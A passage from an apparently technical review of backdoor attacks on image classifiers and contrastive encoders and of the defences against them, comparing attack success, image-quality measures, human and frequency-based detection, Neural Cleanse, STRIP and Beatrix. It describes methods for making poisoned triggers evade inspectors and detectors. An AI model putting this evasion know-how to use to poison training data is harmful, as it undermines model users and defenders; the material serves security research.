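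A trigger that changes with every image is easiest to learn if the attacker can train the encoder directly. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) hides a string in each image, as Li and colleagues did, then fine-tunes an already trained encoder to move the representations of these images towards that of a reference picture from the target class. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time with an encoder fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for another dataset, STL10. Because the training objective directly requires images with different triggers to have similar representations, the result does not show that an encoder would learn this from poisoned data alone.

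An attacker who only supplies unlabelled pictures has to rely on the victim's contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to match two randomly altered versions of the same picture, such as versions with different crops and colours. If the attacker puts a trigger on pictures of trucks, one version may show mainly the trigger and the other mainly the truck, so the encoder learns to associate the trigger with trucks, an effect called alignment.

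Contrastive training also pushes different pictures apart, which is called uniformity, and this works against a fixed trigger. In the earlier example, the contrastive loss was 0.34. If a shared trigger raises the similarity to one of the two non-matching items from 0.1 to 0.7, the loss rises to 0.63. The encoder can lower it again by ignoring the trigger.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, train a generator g to produce triggers that survive both the random changes and the spreading. Their method, BLTO, solves two linked problems. The inner problem trains a surrogate encoder f on data that includes triggered pictures of the target class, as the victim later will. The outer problem adjusts the generator to maximise the average of

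similarity( f(t₁(g(x))), f(t₂(r)) ).

Here x is any clean picture, r is a picture of the target class, and t₁ and t₂ are random alterations. For example, the generator is trained to make a triggered picture of a frog have nearly the same representation as a picture of a truck, even after cropping and colour changes.

Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and tested three methods of self-supervised training. They compared BLTO with SSL backdoor and CTRL, two earlier attacks with fixed triggers. The table gives the range of success rates over the three methods:

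| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL backdoor | 12.9–20.8% | 10.2–41.6% | 6.2–13.9% |
| CTRL | 23.9–34.8% | 53.5–85.7% | 35.6–46.6% |
| BLTO | 84.6–94.8% | 86.2–92.1% | 96.5–99.8% |

Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about one percentage point. With 100 equal classes, however, 1% of the data equals the number of pictures in the whole target class. When the victim also blurred the training pictures at random, BLTO's success on ImageNet-100 rose slightly, from 98.6% to 99.1%, while CTRL's fell from 35.6% to 1.0%. I-BAU, a defence that uses adversarial training, lowered BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 56.9%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

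To find out why BLTO works, Sun and colleagues measured alignment and uniformity on the poisoned pictures during training. Compared with the fixed triggers, BLTO brought the two versions of each picture closer together and left different poisoned pictures less spread out. Sun and colleagues suggest that uniformity penalises BLTO's triggers less because the triggers adapt to each picture. If so, variation would make a trigger easier to learn in this setting. But they base this suggestion on how the triggers look, and their main comparison uses fixed triggers that were not optimised in the same way, so the advantage could come from the optimisation alone.

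Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, point to another requirement: the encoder also has to ignore the rest of the picture. Suppose the target is "dog" and the trigger is on a picture of a panda. Chen and colleagues split the representation of this picture into a part of size α that points in the direction of a dog and a part of size β at right angles to it, which includes the features of the panda. The similarity to the dog is

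α / √(α² + β²).

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. If training reduces β to 0.2 and leaves α unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.95, although the encoder does not detect the trigger any more strongly.

Chen and colleagues hypothesise that earlier poisoning attacks failed because β stayed too large. The formula is a mathematical identity and does not prove this. They tested the hypothesis by combining a target picture and a triggered picture of something else in one image, so that contrastive training would sometimes treat a crop of each as a match. This improved attack success on ImageNet-100 by 1.2% to 45.9% compared with earlier poisoning attacks. A defence that stopped the trigger and the target from appearing together removed the backdoor. This confirms that the encoder learns from their co-occurrence, but it does not separately test the effect of suppressing the other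 features.

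## Can people or image measurements tell the poisoned images apart?

A change that a network can learn to detect may also be noticeable to a person or a program checking the dataset. Papers often use image-quality measures, which compare each poisoned image with its original, to support the claim that a trigger is invisible. Some also show the images to people.

### Four measures of image quality

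Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Hu and colleagues report an MSE of 3.486 for BadHash's poisoned ImageNet pictures. Its square root gives the typical change per pixel, about 1.9 brightness levels out of 255. The PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), or 42.7 decibels. A smaller change has a lower MSE and a higher PSNR, but neither measure depends on where in the picture the change is.

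The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. For matching windows a and b, it is

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)].

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is the variance of that brightness, and σₐ_b is the covariance between the two windows. The covariance is high when both windows get brighter and darker in the same places. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

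Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) puts two images through a trained vision network and measures how much the network's internal features differ. It is 0 for identical images and rises as the features diverge. The hidden-string attack and BadHash use it as their perceptual loss.

### BadHash's image-quality figures

Hu and colleagues compared BadHash with three attacks designed for classifiers, using every measure above except LPIPS:

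| Attack | ImageNet: MSE / PSNR / SSIM | MS-COCO: MSE / PSNR / SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (white square) | 6.179 / 40.2 / 0.999 | 48.433 / 31.3 / 0.995 |
| Turner and co-authors (noise and patch) | 229.996 / 24.5 / 0.690 | 129.293 / 27.0 / 0.716 |
| Hidden string | 115.021 / 27.5 / 0.828 | 211.637 / 24.9 / 0.803 |
| BadHash | 3.486 / 42.7 / 0.988 | 31.570 / 33.1 / 0.929 |

BadHash has the best MSE and PSNR on both datasets, but the plainly visible white square has the best SSIM. If the images were 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, the 18-pixel-wide square covered 324 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.65%. Even if similarity were 0 throughout the square and 1 everywhere else, the average would be about 0.994. BadHash changes the whole image slightly, which lowers similarity a little in nearly every window that SSIM averages over. A strong change confined to a small area can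 therefore score better on SSIM than a slight change to the whole image, even though people notice the strong change more easily.

The white square's ImageNet figures are also hard to believe. All of the change lies inside the square, so dividing the whole-image mean squared change (6.179) by the square's share of the image (0.00646) gives a mean squared change of about 957 there. That is a change of about 31 brightness levels, which is possible only if the corner was already nearly white. The same calculation for MS-COCO gives 87 levels. For the 20-pixel square that Li and colleagues used on ImageNet, the PSNR of 25.6 decibels implies a change of about 149 levels.

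Hu and colleagues may have measured only one picture, or a few, with a bright corner. Their PSNR values are consistent with this, because all eight match the MSE beside them exactly, and averages of PSNR over many different pictures would normally be slightly higher. But the values would also match if Hu and colleagues had averaged the MSE first and then converted it to PSNR. On a typical picture, the white square would have a PSNR of about 27 decibels, so the table probably understates BadHash's advantage over it. But if the figures come from very few pictures, BadHash's own values are also less reliable. The hidden-string result on ImageNet is easier to accept, since Li and colleagues reported nearly the same PSNR, 27.2 decibels.

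### Tests with human judges

In the BppAttack paper, Wang and colleagues argue that pixel distances and SSIM do not match human vision, and they tested their images on people. They followed a procedure from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, the image-warping attack by the same pair who made the input-aware attack. Wang and colleagues took 25 German traffic-sign pictures, made an altered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people, who had first learned how the attacks work, then had to decide whether each of the 50 pictures was altered. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies:

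| Attack | WaNet study: altered / untouched | BppAttack study: altered / untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% / 6.1% | 4.2% / 5.9% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% / 10.1% | 2.3% / 7.2% |
| Stripes | 2.7% / 2.6% | 1.7% / 2.8% |
| Reflection | 2.3% / 13.1% | 5.2% / 14.5% |
| WaNet (warping) | 38.6% / 17.4% | 42.0% / 21.8% |
| BppAttack (fewer brightness levels) | not tested | 50.7% / 48.1% |

Both columns matter, because a judge who called every picture untouched would be right about all the untouched ones but miss every altered one. In the BppAttack study, people called 49.3% of BppAttack's pictures altered and 48.1% of the untouched ones, so they were guessing. They called 58.0% of the warped pictures altered, but only 21.8% of the untouched ones. Warping was much harder to spot than the older triggers, but people could still detect it, despite the word "imperceptible" in WaNet's full title.

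The blended pattern was among the easiest to spot, although a faint blended square had the highest PSNR in Li and colleagues' comparison. The two blended triggers may have differed in pattern and strength, so these results don't directly test whether PSNR predicts how easy a trigger is to spot.

These judges had an advantage over someone checking a real dataset, because they knew what to look for and their set contained an untouched version of every altered picture. The test in *Megatron* (2024), which presents a clean-label attack on vision transformers, was easier still. Volunteers saw each original next to its poisoned copy, in random order, and had to pick the poisoned one. For about half of the samples, they chose correctly less than 48% of the time, which is close to guessing. They did better on the other half, and some of those copies may have been easy to pick out.

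Neither WaNet nor BppAttack uses a trained generator, so their success with human judges is not evidence that people would miss the changes made by the hidden-string attack or BadHash. Li and colleagues say their pictures look natural, and Hu and colleagues show magnified residuals, but neither group measured how often people notice the change. Hu and colleagues also observe that the hidden-string noise is easy to see in pictures with strong colour contrasts.

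### Wrong labels are easier to find than altered pixels

The judges in the traffic-sign tests had to find altered pixels, but someone checking training data can also look for wrong labels. In the hidden-string attack on ImageNet, about four out of five pictures in the target class would be mislabeled at a 2% poison rate.

With clean-label attacks such as BadHash, only the altered pixels can reveal that a picture is poisoned. Xiang and colleagues, whose 2026 attack hides a trigger in AI-generated training pictures, argue that generated pictures make inspection even harder. These pictures usually contain small flaws anyway, so an inspector who notices something odd may attribute it to the image generator.

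In WaNet and BppAttack, the attacker trains the model, so the user could only notice the altered, unlabeled images that the attacker submits later to activate the backdoor.

### Traces in the frequency spectrum

A program can look for alterations that people miss. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park et al., 2021) uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies describe rapid changes from one pixel to the next.

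A row of four pixels, all with brightness 100, has a DCT value of 200 at frequency 0 and zeros at the three higher frequencies. Adding the faint noise (+2, −2, +2, −2) leaves the first value at 200 but changes the other three to 1.5, 0 and 3.7. A person would hardly notice a change of two brightness levels, but it is obvious at the highest frequency, where the value was zero before.

Natural pictures are rarely this uniform, but their high-frequency content is weak. It falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so it is about a hundred times weaker at ten times the frequency. Zeng and colleagues found unusually strong high frequencies in pictures with every trigger they examined, though the cause depends on the trigger. A patch has sharp edges, blending two unrelated pictures increases the differences between neighbouring pixels, and optimised noise often varies rapidly from pixel to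 pixel. GANs leave traces because they build a large picture by enlarging smaller ones, which is called upsampling. Upsampling could also affect many trigger generators, because their decoders turn a compact representation into a full-sized picture.

Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the frequency spectra of clean pictures and of similar pictures with simple alterations, such as random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The training data contained no real triggers, but the detector identified an average of 98.5% of triggered pictures across three datasets. It identified 90.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a BadNets patch, while a comparison detector that worked directly on pixels identified 1.4%.

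The detector also raised false alarms. On German traffic signs, it caught 100% of one type of trigger with an overall accuracy of 93.96%. Half of the test pictures were clean, so it must have wrongly flagged about 12.1% of them. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was only about 2.3%. At the traffic-sign rate, a set of 10,000 pictures with 100 poisoned ones would have nearly 1,200 clean pictures flagged, and only about one flagged picture in thirteen would be poisoned. Someone building a large dataset might accept losing that many clean pictures, but in a running system each false alarm rejects a legitimate picture.

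The detector also transferred less well than its detection rate suggests. A version trained on CIFAR-10 caught at least 96% of triggered traffic signs but also flagged about 63% of clean ones. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies removed most of these false alarms, but detection of the blended pattern fell from 96% to 46%.

### How attackers responded

Zeng and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a trigger that leaves no visible trace at high frequencies. They optimised a fixed trigger, smoothing it at every step. On CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 10%, it succeeded 97.3% of the time, while smoothing existing patches gave an average success rate of 75.5%. When they retrained the detector on pictures with the optimised trigger, it classified 82.5% of test pictures correctly for that trigger. It also detected 89.4% of pictures with smoothed triggers it had not seen.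 Retraining on an ordinary smoothed patch had not generalised in this way.

Their tests did not include the hidden-string attack. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) later ran the frequency detector on it in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*. The detector was 94.8% accurate on traffic signs and 85.3% accurate on celebrity faces, compared with 50% for guessing. A trigger can therefore differ for every picture and still leave the same kind of statistical trace in all of them.

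Zhong and colleagues designed a generator to avoid leaving this trace, for an attacker who controls training. For each pixel value, the generator computes the probabilities of raising and lowering it by one level. A random draw then determines whether the value rises, falls or stays the same. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, the value stays the same 97% of the time. The objective rewards a successful backdoor and penalises the number of changed values.

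The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on both datasets, and the frequency detector was only 49.7% and 49.9% accurate, no better than guessing. On the traffic signs, the trigger changed only 0.73% of the values, which gives an MSE of about 0.0073 and a PSNR of nearly 70 decibels. The paper says the trigger alters less than 1% of pixels, but its own figure for the faces is 2.13%.

To evade the detector, the changes had to be both small and few. Without the penalty on the number of changes, the generator changed nearly half of the values, and the detector identified more than 90% of the pictures even though each value changed by only one level.

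An attacker can also choose the frequencies directly. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for which frequency bands to alter and by how much, and penalises large changes to the spectrum. The attack needs no separate penalty for pixel changes because the DCT preserves the overall size of a change. In the four-pixel example, the squared changes add up to 16 in both the pixels and the DCT values. A limit on overall size therefore does not determine which frequencies the trigger uses, so the attacker has to control them separately.

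*Rethinking CNN’s Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* finds that high-frequency components are more easily disturbed, which gives attackers another reason to prefer low frequencies. Defenders can exploit the same weakness without identifying the poisoned images. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) proposes an invisible attack on selected frequencies and two defences that weaken such triggers by altering the spectrum of every input.

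### Vision-language models as inspectors

Vision-language models process pictures and text together, so they can answer questions about a picture or compare it with its label, which makes them well suited to finding wrong labels. The CGD defence, which uses the vision-language model CLIP in this way, completely stopped the label-only attack GCB on CIFAR-100. Checking for wrong labels would not detect a clean-label attack, because its labels are correct.

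Detecting triggers by asking a model whether a picture contains one is harder. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), a defence for face recognition, collects several verdicts on each picture and takes a majority vote. Individual verdicts often misclassified unaltered faces as poisoned. The vote corrected many of these false alarms but still misclassified some unaltered faces.

When the trigger is a natural object, such as a red flower next to a dog, a vision-language model can easily recognise it, but nothing about that one picture is suspicious. The evidence is that flowers keep appearing with the same label, which an audit of one picture at a time would miss.

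Attackers can also use these models, and the attack that drew flowers into pictures used one to check its edits. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) poisons the training data of image generators so that they add a logo without any trigger. The paper gave the same inspection questions to human judges and to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model. An attacker with access to the defender's model could run the audit in advance and release only the pictures that pass.

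## Why do defences built for fixed patches miss these triggers?

Many early defences assume that one trigger works on many different images, as a fixed patch does, and look for signs of this. Nguyen and Tran studied an attacker who trains the model, while Li and colleagues studied one who hides a string in training images. Both groups argued that input-specific triggers break the defences' assumption, and both reported that their attacks got past all the main defences of the time that they tested. Their argument explains some of these results, but others have more to do with the size of the trigger or the way the test was set up.

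Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) openly designed their defence, STRIP, for triggers that work on any image, then tested it on one that depended on the picture's class. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to respond to a patch on pictures from seven classes and to ignore it on the rest. The patch succeeded 98.2% of the time on the seven classes, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. They concluded that STRIP, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet all appeared ineffective against such triggers, and left the problem to future work. They also thought that an attacker wanting a different trigger for each input might use adversarial perturbations instead, which require no access to training.

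### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse examines a finished model using a set of clean images. For each class c, it searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

L(f(x(1 − m) + p·m), c) + λ·|m|

over all the clean images x. The first term is low when the model f gives the stamped images the label c. The second is the total size of the mask, so the search prefers small patches, and the constant λ balances the two. Making a clean model label every dog, ship and frog "aeroplane" should require a large change. In a backdoored model, the attacker's patch provides what *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes as a shortcut to the target label, so the mask for that class should be unusually small.

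Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying 6 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 8.9. The smallest mask is 59 below the median, so its anomaly index is 59 / 8.9, or 6.6. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when the index is above 2, so it would report one here. If the mask of size 12 had size 62 instead, the smallest mask would be the one of size 60, with an index of 1.2, and Neural Cleanse would not report a backdoor.

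If each trigger works only on its own image, Neural Cleanse's search cannot recover a trigger that works on all of them, because the generator never makes one. Nguyen and Tran found an anomaly index below 2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse did catch the model they trained without the penalty on reuse, so varying the trigger between images was not enough to evade it. A model whose triggers cannot be reused may still have a high index if it also responds to a simpler pattern that the attacker did not intend, as the sunset attack's model did to a purple filter.

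The same reasoning does not explain the results for the hidden-string attack on faces, where a trigger borrowed from another face almost always worked. A single noise pattern could therefore send most faces to the target label. Neural Cleanse searches for this kind of pattern, but it penalises large masks, and the noise covers the whole image. Gao and colleagues point out that large fixed triggers can evade Neural Cleanse too. Both attacks that Li and colleagues used for comparison had a small square trigger, so their tests cannot separate the effect of the trigger's variation from the effect of its size.

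Li and colleagues also got mixed results. With a ResNet-18, the hidden-string attack had a lower index than the two squares on both datasets. With a VGG-16 trained on faces, it had the highest index of the three. They still count this as a success for the attack, because the pattern that Neural Cleanse reconstructed was meaningless, while the patterns for the other attacks resembled the real squares. A meaningless pattern doesn't help a defender identify the trigger, but a user who only has to decide whether to trust the model could reject it on the index alone.

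Neural Cleanse is unreliable even for fixed patches. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) treats an index above 2 as 95% confidence that a model has a backdoor, but also reports unstable results when the trigger's size, shape or pattern changes. The 95% figure does not account for the number of classes. If a clean model's mask sizes followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of an unusually small mask. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be about 21% with ten classes and 90% with a hundred. This may help explain why *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) sometimes found very high false-positive rates at this threshold.

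Neural Cleanse's search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the patches it was designed to find, according to *Pick your Poison* (2023). It can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed "trigger" looked like an actual aeroplane, which would explain why the model answered "aeroplane". Evading Neural Cleanse is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is hard to detect. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents an attack on pretrained vision networks.

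### STRIP

STRIP checks each image as it reaches the model. It blends the image with many clean pictures, one at a time, and records the class probabilities that the model gives each blend. If the image carries a fixed patch, the patch should survive the blending and the model should keep predicting the target label with confidence. For a clean image, the blends should confuse the model. STRIP measures this confusion by the average entropy of N blends:

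H = (1/N) · Σₙ (−Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ)

Here yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture carries a patch, and the model gives a blend of it a probability of 0.99 for "aeroplane" and 0.01 for "bird". The entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. If a blend of a clean picture gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four classes, its entropy is about 1.85 bits. If the other blends of each picture give similar values, STRIP compares about 0.08 bits for the patched picture, and about 1.85 bits for the clean one, with a threshold.

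The defender sets this threshold using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test by Gao and colleagues, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 would wrongly reject 1% of them. The patched picture in the example falls below 0.28, and the clean one is well above it. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and at most 1.85% on MNIST.

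Blending changes the image that an input-specific trigger was made for, so the trigger may no longer fit. If so, the model treats the blend much like any other confusing image, and the entropy rises to about 1.85. Nguyen and Tran give this explanation and found that their triggered images had entropies in the same range as clean ones.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Non-reusability means that a trigger made for one image fails on a completely different one, but a STRIP blend still contains the original image at reduced strength. How much the image can change before the trigger stops working depends on what the model has learned.

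The hidden-string attack also produced higher entropies than the two squares, with both networks and on both datasets. A mismatch between trigger and image is a reasonable explanation for ImageNet, where borrowed triggers usually failed, but not for the faces, where they nearly always worked. Blending may instead damage the fine noise that carries the string. Trigger size is a less likely cause here than with Neural Cleanse, because Gao and colleagues detected every image carrying a semi-transparent cartoon that covered the whole picture.

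Li and colleagues describe STRIP's measure as the entropy of the average prediction, but the formula above averages the entropies of the separate predictions. Suppose one blend gets 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "ship", and another gets the reverse. The average of the two entropies is 0.08 bits, so STRIP would treat the image as suspicious. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class, and its entropy of 1 bit would make the image look clean. The published formula measures how confident the model is about each blend, regardless of whether the blends get the same label.

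STRIP can also miss ordinary patches. In tests for a rival defence, *MISA* (2021) showed that a patch can disappear when the clean picture has white pixels in the same place. On some traffic-sign and clothing models, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Patches over the main part of the picture sometimes gave higher entropies than clean images, whereas STRIP relies on triggered images having lower entropies.

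Gao and colleagues had tried to defeat their own defence by training a model on blends of patched pictures with random labels. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered images had similar entropies. But the entropies of the clean images rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which would alert a defender. Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger mode has no such obvious side effect.

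### SentiNet and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the model's prediction. SentiNet uses such maps to find a compact region that may contain a trigger. It cuts out this region and pastes it onto other images with known labels. If the model mislabels most of these images with high confidence, SentiNet rejects the original image.

An input-specific trigger can defeat either of SentiNet's steps. If the trigger covers the whole picture, there may be no compact region to cut out, a problem Gao and colleagues also expected with large fixed triggers. If the trigger is non-reusable, meaning it works only on its own image, pasting it onto another has no effect, even if SentiNet has found the right region.

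Nguyen and Tran ran only the Grad-CAM step, not the pasting step. The heat maps clearly marked the triggers on images from BadNets and two other attacks, but the highlighted areas were spread out on images from their own attack. They suggest that the model has to compare the trigger with the rest of the picture, so both matter equally to its prediction. This explanation fits the purpose of cross-trigger mode, but they show only example images and give no detection rate.

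For the hidden-string attack, the Grad-CAM maps failed to single out the trigger and, with a VGG-16, differed considerably between poisoned images. Li and colleagues also tried two triggers adapted from earlier attacks, a movable block and an optimised pattern, and Grad-CAM located both consistently. But the hidden-string noise covers the whole image, so a map that highlights only part of the image could not have marked the trigger correctly.

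### Fine-Pruning and Mode Connectivity

Some defences alter the model without looking for a trigger. Fine-Pruning runs clean images through the network and removes the neurons that respond least. It assumes that some neurons respond to the trigger and are otherwise idle, as Gu and his co-authors observed in their traffic-sign models.

Li and colleagues argue that a simple fixed pattern needs only a few separate neurons, while a varying trigger is more complicated and may share neurons with the normal task. Pruning would then damage both together. Their results agree with this:

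| Network and dataset | Neurons removed | Faint fixed square: attack success | Hidden string: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet and faces | 20% | Under 10% | Over 95% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 60% | Under 10% | Over 95% |

Nguyen and Tran also pruned their models step by step. Clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate on any of the three datasets, so a defender could not remove the backdoor by pruning and still have a useful model.

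However, the definition of an input-specific trigger does not require it to share neurons with the normal task. A network could use a few otherwise idle neurons to detect a property that all the generator's outputs share. The pruning results therefore describe only the models tested. Neither paper directly measured whether the trigger and the normal task used the same neurons.

Mode Connectivity takes two versions of a network and uses a small set of clean images to train a curve that joins their weights. Each point t on the curve, from 0 at one version to 1 at the other, is a complete model. Models partway along the curve are supposed to lose the backdoor while keeping a low error on clean images. Their error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, should therefore be high.

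On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran found that the two error rates stayed close together. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 clean images. If the clean error there were 10%, the attack would still succeed 70% of the time. Nguyen and Tran list Fine-Pruning and Mode Connectivity as the two model defences that do not assume a fixed trigger, so the failure of that assumption cannot explain these results.

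### DF-TND and Spectral Signatures

DF-TND can test a model without any real images. It starts from random noise, computes an adversarial perturbation and measures how much the model's score for each class rises. In a backdoored model, the target class's score should rise much more than the others. Li and colleagues found that the target class's score did not rise the most on either dataset.

This was the only defence they tuned. Its original settings had been chosen for CIFAR images, so they tried nine combinations and kept the one that ranked the target class highest. The tuning makes the failure more convincing than one at default settings, but does not explain it. The hidden-string model had learned something common to all the encoded images, which a perturbation might have found. The noise may be hard to reach from random images.

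Spectral Signatures searches the training data for poisoned images. It takes the network's internal representation r(x) of every image with a given label, finds the average r̄ and the direction v in which the representations vary most, and gives each image the outlier score

s(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)².

Suppose a class contains 90 clean images with a value of 1 along v and 10 poisoned images with a value of 9. The average is 1.8. Each image's score is its squared distance from that average, so the clean images score 0.64 and the poisoned ones 51.8. Removing the 10 highest-scoring images removes all the poisoned ones.

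Li and colleagues compared 50 clean and 50 poisoned images and found unexpectedly high scores for the clean ones. They attribute these scores to their attack, but the poison rate could also have caused them. In their ImageNet experiment, the target class had about 500 clean images and 10,000 poisoned ones. With the same values of 1 and 9, the average becomes 8.6, and the scores reverse to 58 for the clean images and 0.15 for the poisoned ones. If Li and colleagues calculated the average from the 100 test images alone, both groups would score 16. A fixed patch at the same poison rate should cause the same problem, so this test is weak evidence about input-specific triggers. Li and colleagues also wrote their own version of the defence because they found no released code.

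### Who ran the tests, and what others found

Each attack's designers ran these tests themselves and had an interest in the defences failing. Apart from DF-TND, they mostly used the defences as published, including the default settings for Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and no defender had yet been able to adapt to the attacks. The tests show that a user who relied on the standard tools of 2020 could have accepted a backdoored model, but they leave open whether a defender who knew about these triggers would have detected them. Nguyen and Tran expected effective new defences to appear soon.

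*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison, which tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets, with four network designs and five poison rates. The attacks include Nguyen and Tran's and the hidden-string attack. Baoyuan Wu led the project and also helped create the hidden-string attack, so the comparison is not a fully independent check of that attack.

One of their measures combines attack success and clean accuracy in a single score:

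(drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If attack success or clean accuracy rises, its drop counts as zero. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5. A defence that lowers attack success from 99% to 9% and clean accuracy from 93% to 92% scores (0.90 − 0.01 + 1) / 2, or 0.945.

With a ResNet-18 and a 5% poison rate, most defences weakened the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. Most of them removed BadNets easily. Wu and colleagues single out Blended, which puts the same faint pattern on every image, as consistently difficult. A trigger can therefore resist defences without changing from image to image. In a later revision, *BackdoorBench* (2024) adds that most defences did considerably worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets, so success on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to more varied pictures.

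The comparison also changes the interpretation of three of the early failures. Spectral Signatures was "quite ineffective" on all four datasets, so its failure is not specific to generated triggers. The comparison's versions of Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse performed similarly to plain fine-tuning, because all three retrain the model on clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Li and colleagues, by contrast, describe only the pruning step of Fine-Pruning and used Neural Cleanse only to detect the backdoor. Retraining may weaken a trigger even when the defence fails to recognise it.

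Wu and colleagues found that attacks sometimes survived this retraining better at medium poison rates than at 10%. They attribute this to how well the backdoored model already classified the clean images used for retraining. In one case, its accuracy on those images was 99% at a 5% poison rate, so retraining changed the model little. At 10%, accuracy was 92%, and retraining disturbed the backdoor more.

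## Which defences detect or remove input-specific triggers?

Many early defences search for one trigger pattern that works on many images. Later ones examine how a model processes an image or how its weights react to disturbance, and some repair the image without identifying the trigger. Several of these later defences work well on input-specific triggers, but most of the evidence comes from Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, in which the attacker trains the model.

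### Beatrix: which activations occur together

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* starts from the idea that a backdoored model may label a triggered picture of a frog "aeroplane", but its internal activations for that picture still differ from those for real aeroplanes. Earlier detectors compared average activations, which can overlap between clean and triggered pictures when the triggers vary. Beatrix also measures which activations occur together.

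Each channel of a convolutional layer responds to one feature at every position in the image. If the rows of a matrix v hold the responses of the channels, the Gram matrix is

G = v·vᵀ.

Each entry multiplies the responses of two channels position by position and adds up the results. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions:

- Clean image: (2, 0) and (0, 2)
- Triggered image: (2, 0) and (2, 0)

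Both channels have an average response of 1 in both images, so a detector that compares averages finds no difference. But the entry for the pair rises from 0 to 4 because the channels now respond in the same place. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions by raising the responses to a power p before multiplying them, then taking the p-th root. This gives strong responses more weight, and orders up to 4 were enough.

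For each entry, the defender calculates the median over clean images of the predicted class and the typical distance from that median. Values within ten times that distance of the median count as normal. If the median is 4 and the typical distance is 0.1, the normal range is 3 to 5, and a value of 6 scores (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2. Beatrix averages these scores over all entries and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

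The paper compares detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of triggered images caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On CIFAR-10, with triggers on half of the test images, the scores were:

| Detector | Fixed triggers | Input-aware triggers |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SentiNet | 93.5% | 0% |
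| SCAn (compares average activations) | 93.5% | 33.0% |
| Beatrix | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Beatrix caught 99.0% of the input-aware images, and 95.4% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 4.8% of the clean images. At that rate, if only one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, Beatrix would raise roughly 48 false alarms for each correct one. On the German traffic signs, it flagged only about 0.2% of the clean images.

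Beatrix can also identify the target class from a batch of images. In 43 traffic-sign models, each with a different target, it found 41 of the 43 poisoned classes and wrongly flagged 6 of 1,806 clean ones. With the hidden-string attack on ImageNet, it found the target in 17 of 20 models and flagged no clean class.

The Beatrix abstract compares the method's F1 score of 91.1% with 36.9% for "the state of the art", but the lower score is SCAn's. MNTD, which trains a second network to recognise backdoored models, scored higher than SCAn in the same table, at 69.4%, although it tests whole models rather than individual classes.

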